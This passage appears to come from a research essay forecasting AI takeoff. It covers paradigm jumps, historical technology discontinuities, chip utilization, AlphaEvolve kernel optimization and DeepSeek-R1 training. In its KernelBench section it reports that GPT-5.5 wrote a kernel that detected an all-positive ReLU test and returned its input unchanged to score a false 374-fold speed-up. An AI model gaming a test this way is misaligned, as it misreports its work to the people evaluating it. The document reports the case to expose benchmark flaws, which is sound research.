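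This is close to what their model already allows, since even its lowest cap on software is 6 orders of magnitude above the first automated researchers. But in their model, software would have to double about 19 times to improve that much, with each doubling taking research effort, whereas Byrnes expects one discovery to provide most of the improvement. Nothing of that size has happened in the data they examined. The largest gain they cite is a hundredfold reduction, over three years, in the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

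The takeoff Byrnes describes also doesn't depend on a feedback loop. He grants that the new AI would be good at AI research, but by then it would already be far more capable than people at everything else. Whether *r* is above or below 1 would then make little difference, because the dangerous part would be over before AI did much of the research.

The argument depends on two premises that he does not defend in the same essay. The first is that language models will fall short, which he expects events to settle fairly soon. The second is that the compute requirement is low, which he bases on his own view of what the brain computes. A reader who rejects the first premise has little reason to expect the jump, though a better paradigm could still arrive after language models have automated research.

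### Weak versions first

The most common reply goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has long argued for gradual takeoff. If a much better approach existed, people who stood to make a lot of money from it would probably find a partial version first. That version would do a few things better than existing systems, attract investment and improve in public. An AI can also make up for a missing insight by running faster, at larger scale and in many copies, so it could become useful and widely used well before anyone had the complete algorithm.

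Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare, although he counts nuclear chain reactions as an arguable exception. He replies that gradual progress needs a cause. Some obstacle that is slow to remove would have to hold the new approach back after it looks promising and before it becomes superintelligent, and he cannot think of one. His critics do need to respond to this, but engineering projects often run into bottlenecks that nobody could name in advance, and "many small problems" would be a sufficient answer if each took months.

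*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes revised in February 2026, collects three separate estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve. They are about six, seven and a half and eight months. Such a regular trend suggests that progress in language models consists of many modest improvements. Byrnes thinks this is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, it reflects language models' dependence on enormous amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

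Alternatives to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, are weak evidence for the gradual view. Several, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it, as one would expect if most gains come from scale. But they also learn by predicting text, so they and the transformer may share a limit of that approach.

DeepMind's discovered rules fit the gradual pattern better than the jump Byrnes predicts. The researchers published an early attempt in 2020, and the competitive version took five more years and a larger, more varied set of environments, so anyone following the field could have anticipated it. But this is one case within the existing paradigm, and Byrnes predicts a jump only outside it.

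How soon the next paradigm arrives also depends on how new it has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years. Recent advances always look larger than they will later, so the gaps may be shrinking less than the list suggests. But if the next paradigm is a step comparable to step-by-step reasoning, it could arrive soon and would build on existing models.

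A smaller shift like that would produce a different kind of takeoff from the one Byrnes describes. It would start from models that already know a great deal, owned by companies that already have the chips to use the improvement at full scale. The improvement could therefore spread quickly even though the idea was modest. A takeoff model fitted to past trends would already include some advances of this size.

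### Many researchers searching at once

Byrnes expects people to find the new paradigm, with language models helping as search engines and programming tools do. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate research before the new paradigm arrives, because he doubts that this requires AI to learn continually or from little data. In the AI Futures Project's post, he suggests that AI companies could make up for both weaknesses by updating models often, giving them large stores of notes and training them on what all the deployed copies encounter. The paradigm shift would then come in the middle of takeoff, where it would shorten the forecast most.

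Kokotajlo also asks whether forecasters should model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. A simple version shows what automation could do to that chance. Suppose human researchers alone would find a new paradigm at a rate of 0.05 a year, which makes an even chance after about 14 years, roughly the middle of Byrnes's range. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software research between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If the search for a paradigm sped up by the same factor, the chance of finding one within a year would be 1 − e^(−0.05 × speed-up):

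| Speed-up of the search | Chance of finding a new paradigm within one year |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 8 times | 33% |
| 32 times | 80% |

The starting rate is only an illustration, but the table shows why the omission could matter even if the chance of a new paradigm in any given year is low today.

This search might speed up more than ordinary software research. The parallelization penalty reflects researchers duplicating one another's work. Human researchers crowd around the approach that currently makes money, but a company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could assign some of them to each of a thousand unfashionable ideas. Chips might also limit the search less. If Byrnes is right that a new paradigm will come from experiments on small models, AI researchers could run many of these experiments on a small share of a company's computers. They could also read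 the existing neuroscience literature, about 100,000 papers by Byrnes's count, which he expects to become useful all at once when someone understands in outline how the brain learns.

A commenter in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* suggests that AI built from language models might become superhuman only at the research its makers already do, which the commenter describes as blind empirical tinkering. Extra intelligence brings steeply declining returns in that kind of research. The commenter thinks an AI able to switch to a better line of research would need far less time. If the first automated researchers only do this kind of tinkering, the eightfold speed-up would apply to improving existing methods and might barely change the yearly chance of finding a new one.

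## Nuclear weapons and other sudden jumps in technology

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually because most technologies have, and he names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Chemical explosives improved slowly for about a thousand years. Then, in 1945, a bomb released as much energy as thousands of times its own weight in TNT. Takeoff models project smooth progress, and how much that matters depends on how often technologies jump like this and whether AI is that kind of technology.

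### The first atomic bomb

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts explosives before 1945 at about 0.5 to 2 and the first nuclear weapons at about 4,500.

To express the jump in years, one can extend the earlier growth rate. Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings in a thousand years, or one every 500 years. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more:

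log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings, and 11.1 × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for evidence about the future of AI, used data on individual explosives instead of these round numbers and got about 7,000 years in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. It also tried a straight-line trend and an exponential trend that ignores gunpowder, and both gave more than 3,000 years. All these estimates are slightly low, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery while the weights for chemical explosives cover only the explosive.

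The first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than chemical explosives for the same energy. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average with development included was about $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The comparison is rough and favors the chemical explosives, since their prices leave out the rest of the bomb. Nuclear weapons later became far cheaper, at about $400 a ton based on an American plan from 2013.

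This weakens the bomb as a counterexample to Christiano. His argument is about what people are willing to pay for, so it predicts smooth progress more strongly in explosive power per dollar than per kilogram. But cost per ton was not all that mattered, because one aircraft could now deliver the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT.

Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and a given mass stores far more nuclear energy than chemical energy. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built them, spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists recognized that the weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. And a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass of material to sustain the chain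 reaction.

AI today resembles the atomic bomb project in its heavy spending but not in how late people recognized its potential, since many companies are already pursuing more capable AI. The brain-like AI that Byrnes predicts would be more like the bomb in this respect, because few people would take it seriously until it was nearly finished.

### Ten jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for similar jumps in other technologies. For each trend, it extended the past rate of progress from the last record and counted how many years early the next record arrived. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

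The researchers counted a new record as a discontinuity if it came more than 10 years earlier than the previous trend predicted, and as a large one if it came at least 100 years earlier. They called a discontinuity robust if the previous trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

They examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity and 15 had a large one, but many of these were departures from noisy or sparse data. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Ten events produced them:

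| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
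| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
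| Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These numbers overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes its cases as "heavily skewed" toward large jumps for that reason, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and assumes that a third of the 12 would pass a stricter test like AI Impacts'. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

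The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. If ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, as the Royal Navy's largest warships seem to have been, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

Several of the jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold on some other measure. Early airplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only short distances. Their speed and range both improved year by year, and by the time they could cross the Atlantic, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles followed the same pattern, because an unpowered missile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump.

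Jumps were also more common in measures that few people were trying to maximize. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, and the Paris Gun, which could shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures close to its purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that measured how well a product did its job had no large discontinuities. This supports Christiano's view, since AI companies compete on how useful their systems are.

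The finding most relevant to takeoff is that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Record superconducting temperatures rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

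### The same test for AI

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a discontinuity. AlexNet, the neural network that made a famous advance in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable departure from the trend was a program about four years ahead in 2008.

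The transformer, introduced in 2017, looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a sudden jump. If its advantage grows with compute, it was a modest improvement at the scale of 2017 and became a large one as companies trained bigger models.

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, also seem to have sped up progress without causing a sudden jump. Indices that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, show faster growth since 2024 but no single break. Even if the growth rate doubled, the best models would be only two years ahead of the old trend after two years, far short of the ten that AI Impacts requires. Spending on AI also rose over this period, so reasoning models may explain only part of the faster growth.

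This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a jump counts as a discontinuity only if it equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI improves very fast. The atomic bomb was about 2,250 times as powerful for its weight as the best chemical explosives. That jump equaled thousands of years of progress only because explosives had improved so slowly. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 2,250-fold gain in AI would equal a little over three years of progress and would not count as a discontinuity. Neither would a sudden gain of four orders of magnitude, even though it would cross Davidson's entire effective FLOP gap.

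### Gradual improvement or a threshold

Christiano and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from this kind of history. Christiano, who expects a partial version of any valuable technology to come before the full one, predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

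Yudkowsky agrees that every technology has precursors but denies that they have proportional effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but produced very little power. A chain reaction dies out if each generation of fissions causes 0.999 times as many in the next, but keeps growing if the factor is 1.001. He thinks a small change in design could push self-improving AI past a similar threshold.

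Christiano replies that AI will start to improve itself while people are still doing most of the research. When its contribution grows to match theirs, AI progress would be doubling in about a year. For progress to be doubling every few seconds at that point, AI would have to contribute almost nothing until the last moment. This is a good argument as long as companies use weaker AI in their research. Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if they refuse to, or cannot, and later start.

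Human evolution is the hardest case for Christiano. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Astral Codex Ten maps the 500 million years since the Cambrian period onto the decades of AI history since 1955. On that scale, the roughly seven million years between chimpanzees and humans become about one year.

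Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large ability that had never been useful to them. He argues that AI companies, which are trying to make their systems useful, would not leave such an improvement unused for long. Yudkowsky grants that this makes a difference but still thinks the human case shows that some designs generalize far more widely than others, since the brain that evolved for chipping stone axes could also build nuclear plants. The Astral Codex Ten article concludes that the comparison with human evolution should carry little weight.

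Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became far better at Go than any earlier program. Yudkowsky counts it as a jump. Christiano suspects much of the improvement came from money, because a large team at DeepMind had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI research by the time AI gets close to automating it, which would leave much less room for that kind of surprise.

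The argument would be easier to settle if anyone knew how many major discoveries remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models disagreements about AI risk, treats this number as a central variable. If only a few discoveries remain, the last one could take AI from far below human level to human level. If dozens remain, the last is probably a small step, unless the design barely works until every part is in place. A computer simulation of a whole human brain would probably be like this, since a 99% complete simulation might have almost none of the brain's abilities.

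The computer scientist Stuart Russell named four conceptual breakthroughs that AI still needed, including language understanding and the ability to build on what it has already learned. Progress in language has been rapid since then, so fewer may now remain. If automated coders are likely within a few years, there are probably few discoveries left to make, which is a reason to give a jump somewhat more weight.

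### Davidson's 6%

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson tentatively gives a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human range, worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. He bases this on his judgment, since the FTM cannot produce such a jump.

The historical data give two very different base rates to compare with Davidson's number. Large robust discontinuities occurred in about 0.1% of years in the average trend, so a trend that took ten years to pass through the human range would have about a 1% chance of one. But about 14% of the progress in an average trend came from such jumps, so the chance that a trend reached any particular level during one is much higher. The 14% is probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts chose trends that looked abrupt. Halving it to allow for this would give 7%, close to Davidson's number. Neither rate is exactly comparable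 to his, since both count only jumps worth at least a hundred years of progress.

Smaller jumps could also shorten takeoff a great deal without counting toward the 6%. Davidson's toy calculation uses progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress would cover his whole effective FLOP gap of 4 orders of magnitude. A jump of 2 orders of magnitude would equal five years of progress and take about five years off the calculation's eight-year takeoff.

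## AlphaEvolve and the unused capacity of existing chips

A company can get more effective compute from chips it already owns, because most programs use only a fraction of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most 989 trillion floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The share of this peak that a program achieves is its utilization. For training a language model, engineers calculate it as:

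utilization = (tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) / peak FLOP per second

If AI rewrote a company's code and chip utilization rose sharply, effective compute would jump without any new hardware. Unlike a jump from a new paradigm, this one has a calculable maximum, because utilization cannot exceed 100%.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, across the thousands of arithmetic units in a chip. Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern neural network is matrix multiplication, and Nvidia's chips have special circuits for it called Tensor Cores. On the H100, they do 16 times as many operations per clock cycle as the general-purpose circuits, so a kernel that doesn't use Tensor Cores wastes most of the chip's computing capacity.

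Memory is often the bottleneck because a chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can load numbers. When loading sets the pace, the chip can look fully busy while its utilization drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains. Large models also have to run on many chips at once, which must stop to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead of this communication at roughly 10 to 15% on 64 chips. Arranging the chips in four stages, like an assembly line, loses another 15 to 25% while stages wait for work. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower, because distant machines compete for the same network links.

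Poorly fitted code accounts for much of the rest. A kernel cuts large matrices into tiles that fit the chip's circuits and its small, fast memory. If the tiles are the wrong size, the circuits wait for data or multiply zeros added as padding. The best tile size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and whatever else is using the memory, so each new chip or model design can require new kernels. FlashAttention, the standard kernel for the transformer's central operation, appeared five years after the transformer. Adapting it to the H100's generation of chips took about two more years, according to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

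### Measured utilization

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips, even after the developers optimized their code. Slow restarts lowered the average to 18%. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. They consider 35 to 50% healthy.

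These figures are uncertain because utilization was reported for only about a fifth of the work on Nvidia's clusters, and some of the reports were wrong. One job on 288 chips was reported at 54%, which would have made it among the best on the clusters, but the chips' hardware counters showed 26%. The software had overestimated how much arithmetic the model needed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore built a measure from the hardware counters alone, and it exposed a fault that had made one kind of training 2.5 times less efficient.

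A company's average chip utilization also covers small experiments that nobody has optimized. The largest training runs get far more engineering attention, and a common target for them is above 40% utilization. They may therefore have less room to improve than the company's everyday research.

Utilization can be much lower in inference, when a finished model answers users. To produce one token for one user, the chip loads every weight the model uses and does about two operations with each. An H100 can load about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights. That allows about 3.4 trillion operations a second, a third of 1% of the chip's peak. Companies raise utilization by answering many users at once, so the chip can load each weight once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, the same calculation gives about a third of the peak, but the chip must also store and reload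 every user's conversation, which limits how many users it can serve at once.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs automatically. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop that starts when a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version of the program.

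The system then picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes specific edits. The first AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to make occasional better suggestions. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score. To save time, it tries each program on small tests first and runs the slower tests only on those that pass. The database favors high-scoring programs but also keeps some variety, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that later proves useful.

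AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from language models, whereas its predecessor needed millions. It can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single program. When the researchers replaced its models with a single small one, the results got worse, so the search should improve as language models do.

The team applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel used in training Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. They let it change only the rule for choosing tile sizes, so it could not introduce mathematical errors. They scored candidate rules by running time on Google's own AI chips, using half of the matrix shapes that real users had needed, and used the other half to check that the rule worked more widely. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers would have needed several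 months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, puts the engineers' time at weeks.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention by 32% for a transformer that serves users at large scale. It did this by editing code that a compiler (a program that translates software into instructions for the chip) had already optimized and that engineers rarely touch. This was riskier because a faster version might give wrong answers, so the team compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

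The third result concerns the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processor is mostly idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines, and this formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centers. Google had been using the formula for more than a year by the time of the announcement.

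Later results extend the method but don't include a new figure for Gemini. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review Google DeepMind published a year after the launch, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing fast temporary storage, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made its models about four times as fast in both training and use. Google Cloud now sells access to the system and lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a user that writes kernels with it. The outside companies probably gained more than Google because their code had more room for improvement. The leading AI companies have already tuned their code heavily, so their results should be closer to Gemini's.

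### From a faster kernel to months of progress

A 23% faster kernel that saves only 1% of the total time must have been a small part of the work. If the kernel took a share *f* of training time, it now takes *f*/1.23, so:

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, which gives *f* ≈ 0.05

The kernel accounted for about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have cut training time by only about 5%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it explains why a large speed-up of a single kernel may shorten a whole training run only slightly. Novikov and colleagues do not give FlashAttention's share of the running time, but if it were a fifth, the 32% speed-up would cut the total by about 5%.

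To compare a one-time gain like this with the forecasts of takeoff models, one can convert it into the time that ordinary progress would need to produce it:

months of progress = 12 × log₁₀(multiplier) / (OOM of effective compute gained per year)

At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, the 1% saving in Gemini's training equals about a day and a half of progress, and the scheduler's 0.7% equals about one day. A company would need about 70 savings of 1% to double its usable compute. Even if AlphaEvolve had sped up every part of training by 23%, the gain would have been only about one month of progress.

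Large increases in utilization look like this:

| Utilization before | Utilization after | Multiplier | OOM | Months at 1 OOM a year | Months at 0.4 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 9 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 40% | 100% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 21 |

The last column uses the speed from Davidson's 2023 toy calculation. At that speed, the same doubling of usable compute is worth more than twice as many months. The trend may already include some of the gain.

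The rule counts only the gain in training, but better utilization also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. In the AI Futures Model, doubling experiment compute raises experiment throughput by a factor of at most 2^0.65, or about 1.6, and this higher speed lasts. If software provides half of the yearly OOM, as Davidson and Houlden assume, research that is 1.6 times as fast would add at most about 0.3 OOM in the first year, roughly as much as the one-time gain itself. This extra progress would shrink later as ideas got harder to find, and it would be smaller from the start if the company also lacked researchers.

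### The ceiling and lower precision

At a fixed precision, the most a company can gain from better utilization is a factor of 1 divided by its current utilization, which is 2.5 at 40% and 5 at 20%. The actual gain will be smaller because chips will always need some time to load data and communicate. Even starting from 20%, better utilization could supply at most 0.7 of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of software improvement that Davidson and Houlden's model allows.

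Halving a program's precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, roughly doubles a chip's peak speed and halves the data the chip has to move. The H100's generation added circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, and the next generation added circuits for 4-bit. If a training run at 40% of the 16-bit peak moved to 4 bits and kept the same utilization, it would do four times as much arithmetic per second. Its speed would then be 160% of the 16-bit peak, which a ceiling calculated at 16 bits would seem to rule out.

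Using fewer bits per number could matter more than filling the remaining idle time, but rounding too coarsely can damage a model's training. Nvidia already trains large models with a mixture of precisions, so some of the gain has already happened, and only a few bits are left to remove.

A program can also get past the ceiling by doing less arithmetic for the same result. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. This saves about 2% of the multiplications in a special case.

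### Testing AI-written kernels

Google chose the problems that AlphaEvolve worked on and reported the successes. Independent benchmarks measure how well language models write kernels in general, although some of the best scores have been false.

In February 2025, Ouyang and colleagues released KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, the most common software library for AI. A model has to write kernels that give the same output as PyTorch in less time. The easiest tasks involve one operation, harder ones combine several, and the hardest are complete neural networks. The best models then available matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. CUDA, the language for programming Nvidia's chips, made up only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code, which may be why the models wrote it badly.

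When the models could see their errors and timings and try again, the best success rate rose from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on combinations, but only from 12% to 18% on complete networks.

Others found that the test was too easy to pass. KernelBench accepted answers with errors of up to 1%, a limit that *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened a hundredfold to match production use. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found bigger problems when it tested seven newer models in May 2026. One problem was in the test for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the test and returned its input unchanged, which scored as a 374-fold speed-up.

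The comparison with PyTorch was also unfair. By default, PyTorch does 32-bit matrix multiplication on an Nvidia chip's slower general-purpose circuits. One line of code moves it to the Tensor Cores at slightly lower precision, which can make it up to eight times as fast. Models that used the Tensor Cores therefore appeared to have written excellent kernels when they had only switched a setting that any engineer can change.

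Zhang and colleagues turned on that setting for PyTorch and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average speed fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, and no model beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch did, which could make them unusable with large models.

The kernels can be useful even with an average below 1, because a company could keep the ones that beat PyTorch and discard the rest. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the combinations and 32% of the complete networks. Zhang and colleagues also took the best of five attempts and did not let the models learn from errors, while AlphaEvolve tests and revises thousands of candidates. But a longer search has more chances to produce a kernel that scores well only because of a flaw in the test. For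 one AlphaEvolve kernel, Google avoided this by allowing only changes that could not affect the answer, and for the other, it had experts check the kernel. If such checking still needs people, it will limit how quickly a company can speed up all of its code. Researchers keep building new tests for this reason, including *D2K-Bench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel.

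### Anthropic's fifty-fold speed-up

The largest reported gain comes from a test Anthropic gives each new Claude model. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

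The 52-fold speed-up could not be repeated on a frontier training run, because a run at 20% utilization has room for only a factor of 5 at fixed precision. A 52-fold gain in effective compute would equal 1.7 OOM, or more than 20 months of progress. If all of the speed-up came from utilization, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak. The starting code was probably slow, and the models probably also found ways to do less arithmetic. Code that trains a small model may also avoid most of the communication between chips that slows down a large run.

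The test is still informative about the skill it measures. The task stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects better models, although a later model might have benefited from seeing similar code in training. The task also resembles the small experiments that researchers write in a hurry and never optimize. If those use a large share of a company's chips, an AI that speeds up each one before it runs could raise experiment throughput by much more than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini. Anthropic does not report how much faster its ordinary experiments have become, which would be better evidence about takeoff than the 52.

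### How fast the gains spread

These gains are small compared with what takeoff requires, but they would arrive quickly. Fabs need roughly a year to print enough chips of a new design to match the existing stock, whereas a company can install a better kernel on all its chips as soon as it has tested the code. Google applied AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula to every data center it runs. Forecasters should therefore treat a doubling of utilization as a sudden step of about 0.3 OOM, which could happen within weeks if AI could rewrite all the important code at once.

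Much of the tuning also has to be redone when a company buys new hardware, because a kernel tuned for one chip may be slow on another. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, kernels written by DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of the combined operations on one Nvidia chip and 47% on another. AI could help most with this retuning, by cutting the delay before new chips run well to a few days, compared with the two years that FlashAttention took.

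AlphaEvolve can produce a better kernel in days, but the kernel can improve AlphaEvolve itself only after Google uses it to train the next Gemini. Novikov and colleagues say this feedback loop takes months, and they call AlphaEvolve's gains so far "moderate".

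## Better AI from the same base model

Companies can get better AI without another large training run by improving a base model, the model produced by the large initial training run. A post-training enhancement is anything that makes the base model more capable, such as further training, a web browser or a program that has the model check its own answers. An enhancement can take days and a small fraction of the original compute, so AI can improve a great deal between large training runs.

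### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had built from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes an earlier version called R1-Zero that was trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers software could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the right format. DeepSeek neither showed the model how to reason nor graded its reasoning steps.

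For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training method scored each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones, with limits on how far each step can change it. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

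DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, the score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of the gain came from DeepSeek manually doubling the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, when the score and the typical length both jumped.

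R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the final R1 in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with training on example answers. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built from the same base model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
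| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gains were largest where software can quickly check an answer. The base model's training data ended before the CNMO problems came out, so memorization probably doesn't explain the gain on those problems. R1 improved much less at fixing real software. DeepSeek says testing software fixes takes a long time, so it did little reinforcement learning on that kind of task. This matters for takeoff because fixing software is closer to an AI company's work than competition mathematics is.

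The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is about 2.8 million chip-hours on the same type of chip, or $5.6 million at the same price, so the extra training cost about 5% as much as training the base model. The reinforcement learning took about 12 days on 512 chips, while training DeepSeek-V3 on those chips would have taken more than seven months. The $294,000 doesn't include practice runs on a smaller model or salaries.

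### Compute-equivalent gain

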